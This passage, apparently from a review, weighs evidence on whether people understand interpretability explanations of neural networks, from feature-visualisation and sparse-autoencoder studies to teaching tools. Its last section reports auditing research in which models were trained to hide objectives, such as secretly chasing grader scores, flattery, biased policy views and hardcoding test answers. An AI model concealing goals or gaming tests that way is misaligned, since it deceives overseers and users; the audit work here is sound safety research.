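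Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, were apparently the first to ask people about a model's intermediate parts. They tested people on units in InceptionV1, the classifier with the curve detectors. A unit here is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different places in the image. Participants saw images that strongly activated a unit, often alongside images that barely did, and had to say which of two new photographs would also strongly activate it. The example images were photographs in some trials and synthetic images in others. A program makes each synthetic image by starting with random noise and adjusting the pixels to activate the unit as strongly as possible.

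Borowski and colleagues found that participants chose correctly 92 per cent of the time with ordinary photographs and 82 per cent with synthetic images. Participants also answered almost four seconds faster with the photographs. Without any examples, they were close to chance. The study had included the photographs only as a baseline, and many researchers had expected synthetic images to isolate what a unit responds to.

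Lay participants did about as well as people who knew this kind of network, but only 23 people took part in that comparison, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. The new photographs also came from the extremes of each unit's range, because Borowski and colleagues wanted people to do as well as possible. Scores would presumably be lower with less extreme photographs.

A participant could also pass this test without knowing what in the picture matters. Someone who sees that a unit responds to photographs of dogs may not know whether it responds to the eyes or to the whole face. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a harder test in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered part of each with a plain square. They placed one square where it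 reduced the unit's activity most and the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more strongly. The 323 crowd workers read instructions about images that a machine "favored", so they didn't need to know what a unit was.

Participants who had seen synthetic images answered correctly about 68 per cent of the time, and those who had seen photographs did almost as well. But participants who had seen no examples still scored 60 per cent. They may have guessed that covering the main object matters more than covering the sky. The synthetic images should therefore be compared with 60 per cent rather than 50, which means they added about 8 points rather than 18. They also gave the two lead researchers no clear advantage over photographs when they took the test themselves.

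Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel later ran prediction tests on nine image models, in *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). None of the newer or larger models was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, which was then almost ten years old.

### Descriptions in words

Much of this research has since moved to features found by sparse autoencoders and descriptions written by language models. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three annotators to choose between two texts for each of 50 features. One text strongly activated the feature. The other didn't activate it at all but had a similar meaning, so a vague description would often fit both. The descriptions came from five sources, and the annotators didn't know which source each one came from.

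| Source of the descriptions | Average correct out of 50 | Share known, if the rest were guesses |
|---|---|---|
| SAEExplainer | 43.67 | 75% |
| Claude | 40.67 | 63% |
| GPT | 37.33 | 49% |
| Activation Oracles | 31.67 | 27% |
| Neuronpedia's default | 31.00 | 24% |

The last column is calculated with the formula above. Neuronpedia is a website where researchers look up features, and its default descriptions came from GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model. Activation Oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal states. With the default descriptions, people did only a little better than chance. Guessing would give 25 correct answers on average, and one person guessing every answer would get 31 or more about 6 per cent of the time.

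During training, SAEExplainer, the system that did best, wrote several descriptions of a feature, and another language model wrote new texts to fit each one. The target model then processed those texts, and training favoured the descriptions whose texts activated the feature most.

An ordinary description of a feature can be clear and still lead a reader who understands it to make wrong predictions, as one of SAEExplainer's successes shows. GPT-5 had described a feature in Llama 3.1 8B as responding to third-person singular verbs that end in "-s". A sentence about an analyst who "checks the figures twice" fits that description, but it didn't activate the feature at all. SAEExplainer described the feature as responding to film titles with the word "Hates", and a sentence listing such titles activated it strongly.

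A low score may therefore be due to the description rather than the reader. The same three annotators got 31 answers right with one set of descriptions and almost 44 with another, so they were able to do the task. The result is harder to generalize to other people and features, because He and colleagues don't describe the annotators' backgrounds or explain how they chose the 50 features.

In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) gave five clinicians a similar test on a retrieval model, which finds medical documents relevant to a question. For each of 30 features, the clinicians read a description and a passage, and rated from "definitely not" to "definitely yes" whether the passage would activate the feature. Half the passages did. The average of the five ratings correlated at 0.81 with the correct answers and fell on the correct side of the scale for 27 of the 30 features.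 For the other three, the passage activated the feature but the clinicians, on average, thought it didn't.

This is a good result, but it covers only the best descriptions. Bouchacourt and Brison drew the 30 features at random from the 60, in a dictionary of thousands, that had scored highest in an automated test. The clinicians also work with Doctolib, the French company whose researchers built the system. Averaging five people's answers cancels out some of their individual mistakes, whereas a doctor using the system would normally rely on their own reading.

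The automated test, which replaced the clinicians with a small medical language model, gives some idea of how ordinary descriptions compare. The model's predictions for a much wider set of features had an average correlation of only 0.44 with the correct answers, falling to between 0.23 and 0.33 on collections of documents other than the one used to produce the descriptions. These results don't show whether the clinicians were better at the task than the model, because they judged different features and Bouchacourt and Brison calculated the two correlations differently. But the clinicians would probably also have done worse on a random sample of features.

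Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, chose their features more carefully for a third human check, taking 40 from several layers of a model and including some with low automated scores. Two researchers with experience of sparse autoencoders rated how plausible each feature's explanation was, from 1 to 5. Each explanation covered both what activates the feature and how the feature affects the model's output. The researchers largely agreed with each other (a rank correlation of 0.87) and with the automated judge (0.81 and 0.78).

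However, neither expert had to predict anything. A plausibility rating shows that an explanation seems right to an expert, who might well have given "verbs that end in -s" a high rating. Even when two experts agree, the same explanation can mislead both. Hase and Bansal found that ratings did not predict helpfulness, which is another reason to treat plausibility ratings and prediction tests as separate kinds of evidence.

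### Why language models often replace human judges

A model has too many features for people to test them all. One dictionary for a single layer of Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small model, has 16,384. Showing someone eight texts for each feature would take 131,072 judgments, or about nine working weeks at ten seconds per judgment.

A language model can do the same work quickly, so researchers often use one in place of human participants. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) tests 1,000 features this way. For each feature, the model reads a description and eight passages, four of which activate the feature, and picks the ones it expects to activate it. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one Gemini model writes a description of at most 20 words, then uses it to predict how strongly the feature will activate on each of 50 documents.

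Language models have also replaced people as judges in some tests of image features. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra decide which of two similar images activates a feature more, for 1,000 features at a time. With only a description, it was right 59 to 74 per cent of the time, depending on the images and the model under study. It did better with example images that strongly activate the feature, and better still, at 68 to 77 per cent, when it also saw images that barely activate it. For the medical retrieval model, though, the automated judge did worse with example passages than with descriptions. Neither result shows whether people would find descriptions or examples more useful.

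Some researchers have checked automated judges against people. In *C²R* (2026), three annotators with high-school-level English each made 450 predictions about 30 features. GPT-5-mini's answers matched theirs 97.3 per cent of the time. But the correlation between the features' scores from people and from the model was only 0.74, so one set of scores accounts for just over half of the variation in the other. This could happen if most of the texts were easy and the differences between features' scores came from a few hard ones. The model would then be a reasonable substitute for people on average, but less reliable for judging whether people understand a particular description.

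A language model judge may be very accurate because of what it learned in training. For example, SAEExplainer described one feature as responding to the Dart programming language and its "dart:core" library. Language models are trained on plenty of Dart code, but most patients and regulators haven't read much of it. An automated test can't show that a description assumes too much knowledge for these readers if the judge's training covered all of it.

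A model may also find meanings in a description that people don't, as Gemma did with the word "lack". If the same model writes and judges the descriptions, these meanings could raise the score without helping human readers. Using a second model as the judge reduces this risk, but that model may find the same meanings, as Gemini did with "lack". When Liu and colleagues used a second model, it agreed with the first on 87 per cent of decisions about whether a description of a feature's effects was good enough, and on 80 per cent of decisions about whether the explanation correctly connected those effects to what activates the feature.

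A model's success shows that the description contains useful information, so automated tests are a good way to discard bad descriptions before anyone spends time on them. Researchers still have to test the remaining descriptions with lawyers or patients to find out whether those people can use them.

### What a person learns from a good description

These tests measure recognising and a narrow form of predicting, two of the six kinds of ability in Speith and colleagues' account. Participants show only that they can recognise a feature's trigger, the kind of input that activates it. They don't explore the model themselves, as five PhD students did with the tool in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

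People may be able to tell only roughly what a part of a model does from its description. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examines 722 features that people had labelled by hand, usually in three words or fewer. It reports that 82 per cent of the features shared their label with at least one other, and 40 per cent with nine or more. Identifying one feature among 722 takes about 9.5 bits of information, and the labels provided about 6.65. The missing 2.85 bits leave a reader with the equivalent of about seven features to choose from (2^2.85 ≈ 7.2).

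For example, several features had the label "plural nouns", but according to the labeller's notes, some were active in algebra and others in scientific writing. Someone who read only the label could pass an easy test on any of these features by choosing a text full of plurals over one with none, but would fail if both texts had plurals and only one was about algebra. He and colleagues made their test harder in this way, which is one reason to take the 43.67 seriously.

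A mechanistic explanation also has to cover what a feature does once it is active. Liu and colleagues compared what triggers a feature with the effect it has, using 215 features of Gemma 2 2B that had good descriptions of both. They found the effects by changing each feature's activity and looking at which next words became more likely. Trigger and effect had the same meaning for only 29 per cent of the features. They were different but related for another 64 per cent. For instance, one feature responds to tourism and makes "Malibu" and "Puglia" more likely. The remaining 7 per cent had no clear connection between trigger and effect. One of these features responds to the word "progress" and makes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry" more likely.

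These percentages are uncertain. A language model helped to sort the features, and when the two researchers sorted 40 features independently, they chose the same category for only 70 per cent of them. But trigger and effect would have to match in far more than the estimated 29 per cent of features before a reader could safely infer one from the other.

A feature's trigger can also suggest the wrong direction of effect. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) ranked features in Gemma 2 9B by how their activity was associated with the model's answers across many prompts. After "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Switching off the top-ranked feature barely changed this probability. Switching off the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, so that feature had been lowering the probability of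 the correct answer, even though it was ranked as relevant to the task.

Guo and colleagues chose this example afterwards as an illustration, but their overall results support the same conclusion. Across four pairs of a model and a sparse autoencoder, they switched off single features and compared two ways of predicting whether the output would rise or fall. Predictions based on how a feature's activity and the output normally vary together were right in 17 to 35 per cent of cases. This method presumably does worse than a coin toss because it often predicts no change. It looks only at the last position in the text, so it ignores features that are active only earlier. Predictions based on the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change inside the model, were right in 91 to 97 per cent of cases. A reader who has been told only what activates a feature has even less information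 than the first method uses, because they don't know how the output varied.

For some systems, knowing what triggers a feature comes closer to telling people what it does. The medical retrieval model ranks documents by how well their active features match those of the question. Bouchacourt and Brison describe a question about laboratory monitoring for newborns who take retinoids, which are drugs related to vitamin A. The model ranked a passage about acne patients 4th and the passage with the answer 23rd. The features "laboratory", "retinoids" and "surveillance" favoured the wrong passage, and only "infant health" favoured the right one. A clinician who recognises these triggers can see roughly why the ranking went wrong. But the four features made up only 53 per cent of the wrong passage's match with the question and 35 per cent of the right one's. In a language model, later layers can also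 transform a feature's contribution before it reaches the output.

Showing people a feature's effects might also help them work out what triggers it. Gu and colleagues changed the activity of image features and turned the results back into pictures. Judging from its examples, one feature seemed to concern a bird's pale tail feathers, but it could also have concerned the tail's position or birds in flight. Increasing its activity made the tail whiter, which suggested that the feature concerned colour. Adding such pictures to the examples given to GPT-5.6 Terra improved its predictions in seven of eight comparisons, though by less than two percentage points each time. Gu and colleagues did not run this comparison with people.

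Recognising single features is also not enough to understand a circuit. Suppose a diagram contains ten labelled features, and a reader has an 87 per cent chance of reading each label correctly, as the annotators did with the best descriptions. If the errors are independent, the reader will get all ten right only about a quarter of the time (0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.25). This estimate is too high, because some of the annotators' correct answers were probably lucky guesses. A reader who got all ten right would still have to learn how the features affect one another.

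The features may not even be stable parts of the model. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained several sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting points. On average, 47 of the 50 features that mattered most in one had no match in another, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. The cause was a single direction that dominates the model's internal activity and is split up differently by each autoencoder. A person could therefore learn exactly when one of these features is active, but the next autoencoder might not contain it. The two Gemma 2 models in the study did not have this problem, and removing the dominant direction before training largely solved it in the models that did. Researchers who want to test people on a model's most important features should first check that the same features appear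 when the autoencoder is trained again from a different random starting point.

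## Can people without technical training follow a mechanistic explanation?

The annotators and clinicians who tested feature descriptions only had to match a description with a text. Someone who wants to follow the Eiffel Tower experiment also has to know what layers and token positions are, why copying a state from one run to another is a useful test, and how little a single copy proves. Rabiza lists a lack of technical proficiency among the reasons people may not understand such explanations. That could mean that they don't know the vocabulary, can't read the diagrams, or don't know how to design an experiment that answers their question. It could also mean that the subject is too hard to learn in an hour or two, in which case plainer words and better diagrams won't help much.

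Hardly anyone had studied whether people without technical training can follow a mechanistic explanation when Lincroft and colleagues designed PatchLens. Earlier research on how people read explanations of AI mostly used methods that highlight the influential parts of an input. Lincroft and colleagues ran three studies, two small ones with philosophy students and a larger one with members of the public.

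### Philosophy students try the logit lens

The first study was a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students at a summer school on AI. None had a background in machine learning research, and most knew language models only as users. They followed a tutorial on reading the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B with the logit lens, then explored a question of their own.

Ten students completed the exercise, and nine found something that looked interesting. One wanted to know whether gender stereotypes appear in the middle layers. The student wrote a prompt that paired "man" with "woman", "king" with "queen" and "actor" with "actress", and ended with "pilot". Several layers ranked "steward" highly before the last layer predicted "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student could read this result but didn't know how to generalize from it. That uncertainty was reasonable, since one prompt can't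 establish that a model has a stereotype and the logit lens doesn't test whether "steward" affected the answer.

Several students noticed the second problem themselves. Asked what they would want from a tool, they described a way to test whether the model uses what the lens shows. This is the idea behind activation patching, although the tutorial covered only the logit lens. So people without technical training can see why someone would run such an experiment, but philosophy students probably have more practice than most in asking what a piece of evidence proves.

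The students had more trouble with the fact that a model predicts a next token at every position in the text, not only at the end. An unplanned discussion of this took up much of the session. Afterwards, most students said they understood text generation better, but some felt less able to explain it than before. Those students had been the most confident at the start, and Lincroft and colleagues think they had simply become more realistic.

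In the second study, ten students from a later summer school used the first version of PatchLens for two hours after a short introduction by an instructor. Nine completed a standard usability questionnaire, with an average score of 51.9 out of 100, well below the usual benchmark of 68. The students couldn't navigate the tool without help, and several had forgotten the difference between the logit lens and patching. Two lost confidence in the tool when a bug produced misleading results for a prompt that ended in a stray space. A beginner has no good way to tell such a bug from a finding. Even when the tool works, a patch that changes nothing looks like a failure to a beginner, although a researcher would find it informative. The researchers fixed the bug and moved the instructions into the tool.

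### Learning the parts of a transformer

In the third study, the researchers compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, a website with a similar audience but a different subject. A transformer is the type of network behind today's language models, and it consists largely of stacked attention and MLP layers. The site runs GPT-2, a small, older OpenAI model, and animates the flow of data through it. Users can type their own text and adjust settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of the next token is.

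In 2026, Cho, Kim and colleagues published a full evaluation of their site, *Transformer Explainer* (2024). They recruited 90 people who were interested in text-generating AI but said they knew little about it. For up to 45 minutes, a third used the site, a third read a well-known blog post and a third watched a popular video. Everyone then took the same seven-question quiz, with questions such as why a model has several attention heads in each layer. The site's users answered 73.3 per cent of the questions correctly, significantly more than either of the other groups. The video group rated their understanding about as highly as the site's users did, but scored lower.

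This is fairly good evidence that people can learn the basic parts of a transformer in under an hour. It is weaker evidence about people without technical training, because 30 per cent of the participants had a background in computer science or information technology. Cho and colleagues also excluded 38 of the original 128 participants, mostly for not paying attention. One of their checks used questions about the particular site, post or video, so it may have been stricter for some groups than others.

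The quiz also covered only the parts of a transformer and what each one is for. People need some of this knowledge to follow a mechanistic explanation, but it doesn't explain any particular behaviour. One participant compared their new understanding to "a children's drawing of the solar system in crayon".

### PatchLens against Transformer Explainer

PatchLens displays a model as a grid, with a row for each token of the prompt and a column for each layer. Each cell shows the word that the logit lens ranks first for that token and layer. Users patch a state by dragging a cell from one prompt's grid onto another's, and a third grid shows the result. A guided activity with nine units covers the main ideas.

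The researchers recruited people online who had no formal background in AI but at least a moderate interest in it. Most used generative AI several times a week. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of the two tools, then asked them 13 multiple-choice questions.

| | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average correct answers out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
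| Share of answers correct | 57% | 67% |
| Average self-rated ability to explain the material (1 to 5) | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Median mental demand (0 to 10) | 7 | 8 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |

Each question had four options, so guessing would give 3.25 correct answers on average. Both groups did much better. PatchLens users averaged 1.22 fewer correct answers than Transformer Explainer users, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.78 fewer to 0.34 more. The data are compatible with a large advantage for Transformer Explainer, no difference, or a very small advantage for PatchLens. The study could reliably detect only a difference of 2.2 questions or more, so a decisive comparison would need many more people.

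Other features of the study make the difference harder to interpret. Nobody took the test beforehand, so the scores don't show how much anyone learned. The Transformer Explainer group was more interested in learning about AI from the start, though adjusting for this and one other imbalance left the gap at 1.28. The gap shrank to 0.54 when the researchers put back six people they had excluded for reasons such as changing their answers to get into the study. One question was about the model's "weights", a word the guided activity in PatchLens never uses. Without that question, the gap was 0.91 out of 12. Transformer Explainer stayed ahead in every version of the analysis, so it may well have taught these facts slightly better, but the evidence is weak.

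The two groups rated their own understanding almost equally, even though their scores differed. To compare ratings with scores, Lincroft and colleagues converted both to percentages. On that scale, PatchLens users rated themselves 4.8 percentage points above their scores on average, and Transformer Explainer users rated themselves 10.5 points below. The conversion is rough, since a person who chooses 3 on a five-point scale doesn't necessarily expect to get half the questions right.

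### What the test left out

A larger study with the same test would still not show whether people can follow a mechanistic explanation, because the test covers only general facts about how chatbots produce text. The researchers limited the questions to what either tool could teach. Topics included why a chatbot might cite a court case that doesn't exist, how a chatbot's memory feature works, why models can take in only so much text, and what "99% sure" means when a model writes it next to a false statement (it is generated text like the rest of the sentence).

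These are useful things to know, but the test left out patching, which PatchLens has and Transformer Explainer lacks. No question showed a patched run and asked what followed from it. A person could answer all 13 questions correctly without knowing what a layer is, and someone who understood exactly why the patched model output "Paris" might still not know how a chatbot remembers earlier conversations.

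The prompts people typed give some indirect evidence of understanding. PatchLens users wrote 78 different prompts from scratch, and many were sensible experiments. One unit of the tutorial shows that a model has access only to what is in the prompt, using an unfinished sentence about a favourite colour that the user supposedly mentioned earlier. One participant followed it with "What is my mother's name again? I told you yesterday". Another unit gets the model to continue a pattern of false sums. One participant instead wrote that cats are made up of small mice, and left the model to fill in what dogs are made up of. These participants understood the tutorial's examples well enough to keep the design of the experiment and change its content.

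However, differences between the two tools make the contrast between 21 people and one less impressive. Each unit in PatchLens included a suggestion that users try a prompt of their own, and the grid stays empty until someone runs a prompt. Transformer Explainer opens with an example already in place. The contrast therefore shows that people will experiment when given a suggestion and an example to copy, but not that they read the results correctly. One participant spent a long time dragging and dropping and concluded, "I don't think I got it to work".

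Mental demand was the only rating on which the two tools clearly differed. PatchLens users found the work less demanding, and ten of them rated it below 7, compared with two Transformer Explainer users. PatchLens may present difficult ideas more clearly, or its users may have met fewer of them, since the tutorial avoids most of the field's technical terms.

### ELIA's written explanations

Another approach is to leave the diagrams complicated and have an AI model describe them in words. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a website that does this for OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. A second model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, takes each diagram and a summary of the data behind it and writes an explanation.

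For the prompt "The capital of France is", ELIA's first page shows which words influenced the answer, with "France" on top. The second compares the model's internal state with its average state for various kinds of task, and shows that it resembles the average for naming capitals. The third traces features from layer to layer. Early layers have active features for articles and for information about countries, middle layers for "country-related terms", and late layers for "geographical knowledge". The written explanation describes this as a progression from grammar to geography.

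A reader can easily follow this story but wouldn't learn much from it about how the model arrives at Paris rather than Lyon. The labels, which Qwen also wrote, are mostly too vague to explain that.

ELIA also checks the written explanations for faithfulness. Qwen first lists the factual claims in its own text. A program then compares any numbers with the data, and Qwen checks the claims that the program can't. Between 87 and 100 per cent of the claims passed, depending on the type of explanation. Eidt and Feldhus recognise that a model checking its own work is a problem, and they use fixed rules to restrict its judgments.

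The rules don't seem strict enough. One explanation included the claim that high activation in the last layers suggested the model was confident in its answer. Qwen approved this claim on the grounds that late layers generally combine information to produce the output. But a feature can be strongly active without the model being confident, and a general belief about late layers isn't evidence about this run. People who understood the explanation perfectly would have come to believe a claim that the data don't support.

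Eidt and Feldhus tested the website on 18 undergraduates in computer science. Each answered three multiple-choice questions about each of the three pages. Those with little experience of language models averaged 95 per cent correct, those with some experience 98 per cent, and the most experienced 100 per cent. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30, which was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the written explanations helped bridge the gap between novices and experts.

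The data don't support this conclusion. Novices missed about half a question out of nine on average, so there was almost no room for a gap to appear. No group used the diagrams without the written explanations, so we can't tell whether the students needed the explanations. The questions may have been easy for anyone who could see the diagrams.

The correlation is also too uncertain to show that experience didn't matter. With 18 people, a correlation of 0.30 has a 95 per cent interval from about −0.2 to 0.7, and at the upper end experience would matter a great deal. Scores in the study did tend to rise with experience.

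Even if the conclusion were right, it would apply to computer science students, who are new to language models but not to computing. They also often relied on the person running the session for context, so it is unclear how much of their success came from the written explanations.

### Are language models an especially hard subject?

*Thinking Like a Scientist* (Zhao, Michal and colleagues, 2025) assigned 605 US adults to one of four topics: language models, fairness, diversity or the assumptions built into datasets. For each topic, one group used an interactive article, a second read the same content as a PDF and a third read nothing. Everyone answered questions about their topic before and after. Scores generally rose on the other three topics, but on language models they fell in all three groups.

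Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are harder to grasp because they work with probabilities and are less intuitive. Lincroft and colleagues think the problem may instead be what the interactive article shows people. It lets readers hide a word in a sentence and see which words a model would put there, but it doesn't show the model's internal states.

Neither explanation accounts for the drop in scores in the group that read nothing. They never saw the article, so it can't have confused them, and a difficult subject wouldn't make their scores fall between two tests on the same day. A simpler explanation is that the second test was harder. The interactive group's first questions were about a company that withdrew a model for summarising scientific papers, and the later ones were about a lawyer who uses ChatGPT to draft a court document. The other groups presumably answered the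 questions in the same order.

The results for fairness make this more likely. People who read nothing about fairness improved from 0.39 to 0.75 between the two tests, and they can't have learned that much from answering two questions. The two tests on each topic evidently differed in difficulty, so comparing groups is more informative than looking at one group's rise or fall. Across all four topics, people who read nothing scored 0.04 lower than those who used the interactive articles, after adjusting for their first scores, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

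The questions were also about the risks of using AI, such as false citations and bias. Somebody could have learned a lot about how a model fills in a missing word without answering them any better. The study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary people can't understand how language models work.

### Does learning how a model works change how people use it?

Most people who learn about language models will still use them through a chat window that shows none of what they learned. Two experiments in schools tested whether such lessons make a difference in that setting, with apparently opposite results.

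In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned final-year high school students to either read or not read a text explaining how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it properly. The students then solved maths puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, half of which was wrong. They followed the wrong advice 52.1 per cent of the time, and reading the text did not significantly reduce this. According to the summary by Lincroft and colleagues, it did make students ignore correct advice more often.

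This may be because the text gave students a reason to distrust ChatGPT in general but no way to recognise a wrong answer. Someone who knows that a model produces likely text knows that any answer could be false, but they still have to work through a maths puzzle themselves to find out whether the model's answer is wrong.

Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, had more success with younger pupils. Of the 116 pupils in their study, aged about 13 to 15 and all at one French school, 76 attended a two-hour workshop. They learned how language models generate text and why they make mistakes, and practised judging answers and improving prompts. Two days later, all 116 pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information.

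Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5 per cent of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7 per cent for the others. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 27.9 per cent for the others. The workshop pupils' final answers were slightly better, averaging 11.38 out of 20 against 10.29.

Classes were assigned to the workshop by timetable, so the groups may have differed beforehand, for example in science ability. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and those who took it may have been more diligent. Some of the effect may also have been general caution, as with the high-school students. Workshop pupils accepted fewer of the good prompts too (74.4 against 79.2 per cent, a difference that could be chance), and the groups did not differ reliably on a combined measure of how well they distinguished good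 prompts from bad ones. But workshop pupils were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct and asked more questions when they needed to, so they had not just become more suspicious.

The practice may explain why the workshop worked better than the text. If so, teaching people how a model works might add little to teaching them what to do when it fails. Clerc and colleagues can't separate the effect of the practice from that of the explanation, because every pupil in the workshop had both. They would need a third group that practised without hearing how models work.

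Neither study taught a mechanistic explanation of a particular behaviour. Such an explanation could be more useful than a general lesson because people can learn from it when to be careful. For example, employees who learn that a model has a circuit for copying earlier sequences have a specific reason to check the spelling of a customer's name throughout a letter.

### Vocabulary, display, experiments or subject matter?

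Unfamiliar vocabulary is an obstacle, but designers can remove much of it. In the comparison of the two tools, 13 of the 29 Transformer Explainer users complained about unfamiliar terms or missing background knowledge, but only 3 of the 32 PatchLens users did. PatchLens introduces few terms beyond "token" and "next-token prediction". These numbers come from short written comments, which two researchers often classified differently before resolving their disagreements, but the difference is large. It shows that people can use the logit lens without learning most of the field's vocabulary. They may not be able to understand a full explanation that way, because a circuit diagram needs names for its parts.

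People had trouble with the display in every study that tried to show them a model's internal states. Researchers usually present logit lens results as a heatmap, a grid in which colours stand for numbers. Ten of the 13 philosophy students had little or no familiarity with heatmaps, and they struggled to connect the grid with the model. ELIA's heatmap got the lowest rating for ease of use in that study, and its main circuit graph overwhelmed some users with detail. The students much preferred a plot that showed similar tasks as nearby points. PatchLens puts words in the cells instead of relying on colours, but 12 of its 32 users still had trouble understanding what the rows, layers or cells meant.

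Lincroft and colleagues conclude that PatchLens users found the interface difficult, not the material. That fits the 11 people who had trouble finding or using the controls. It fits the other complaint less well, because the rows are token positions and the columns are layers, and a person who can't say what they mean is missing a basic fact about the model. The display follows the model's structure so closely that learning to read the grid can't be clearly separated from learning the subject. Six people said the tool became easier with use, which suggests that more time would help with both.

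Designing experiments was probably the hardest part for the philosophy students. They could ask good questions and write single prompts, but they also had to deal with code and with a method that works well only when the next token is predictable. One student, who was studying rhyme, had to rewrite a prompt because the model predicted a common word that didn't rhyme. Another produced too many graphs to look at. PatchLens avoids most of these problems by supplying tested prompts and letting people change the content. This is enough for someone who wants to see how an experiment works, but an auditor investigating a new suspicion would also need to design the experiment.

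None of these studies shows that the subject is too hard for people without technical training. Philosophy students worked out why they would need something like patching, and PatchLens users did better than chance on every topic in the test. But the explanations were very simple. Participants without technical training read single states or copied one state at a time, and only computer science students saw a whole circuit. A circuit with dozens of connected features could be too hard for most people, even with a plain-language explanation and an excellent display.

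Many of these learners also had someone to help them. The philosophy students had instructors, and several said they trusted the logit lens because of their conversations with the instructors rather than its results. ELIA's users had the person running the session. A rejected job applicant who was sent a circuit diagram to explain the decision would have no such help.

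## Do trained users draw the right conclusions, and do people notice when they have misunderstood?

Technical training removes many of the obstacles laypeople face, because an interpretability researcher knows what a layer is, can read a heatmap and can design an experiment. Researchers can still draw the wrong conclusion from what they see, and they may feel as sure of it as they would of a right one.

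### Five researchers explore a news classifier

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* presents SAEfarer, a tool for studying why a text classifier makes the mistakes it does. In the main test, the classifier sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. A sparse autoencoder splits the model's internal states at one layer into 6,144 features, with eight active on each token. For every feature, the tool collects the articles that activate it and counts how the model classified them. A user can look up, for instance, which features are associated with science articles that the model wrongly labels Business, then read examples to see what those articles have in common.

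Five PhD students who researched interpretability or explainability, and already knew about sparse autoencoders, tried the tool in two-hour video calls. After a tutorial, they answered practice questions about a different model so the researchers could check that they were reading the displays correctly. They then spent 30 minutes exploring the news classifier however they liked.

The students gave the tool a good usability score, 79 out of 100 on average. The paper doesn't report whether their conclusions about the classifier were correct, and their comments suggest they sometimes couldn't have known. Some found features with high error rates where the model's errors looked reasonable. The tool showed only a few words around each active token, so they couldn't tell whether the model was wrong or the article had the wrong label in the dataset. Pasting those words into the tool's test box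 didn't always reproduce the feature's activity, because the rest of the article affects it. One student thought the quality of the autoencoders would limit the tool.

SAEfarer's rankings show only correlations, as the paper acknowledges, so even someone who reads every display correctly can't tell whether a feature causes an error. For example, a feature for company names might be active in many science articles that the model mislabels as Business just because those articles often mention companies.

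### Looking for a planted objective

Researchers can score people's conclusions about a model only if they know the right answer, and one way to know it is to build a flaw into the model themselves. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the system that grades its answers, in ways its developers wouldn't want, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, while the others could also inspect its internal states and its training data.

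So experts can reach a correct conclusion about a model that has learned to hide something. It is less clear how much mechanistic explanations contributed, because the successful teams had several advantages over the fourth and some of the methods in the study don't use the model's internals. One is to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own, which can reveal things it has learned not to say as an assistant. A team could also find the objective in the training data without learning how the model carries it out.

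In a fair comparison, the same auditors would work on the same problem with and without interpretability tools, but people can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent could always chat with the model, and in some runs it also had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

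With chat alone, the agent identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tools, which used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, raised success to 52–58 per cent. Tools that read or changed internal states did less well. They raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three or four points on models with stronger training against confessing. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model.

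Sparse autoencoders did help in particular cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, and in 8 of 16 when it could also see active features about AI governance and criticism of government. It then asked about AI policy until the bias showed. (Several other tools did better still.)

In other cases the agent failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder showed features for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", a strong hint, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Another tool made models more "honest" by changing their internal states. Those models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these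 false leads. Human experts may be better than a small AI model at following up such clues, but they would still need to form a correct hypothesis from a correct label, which takes a different skill from reading the label.

### What does success at an audit show?

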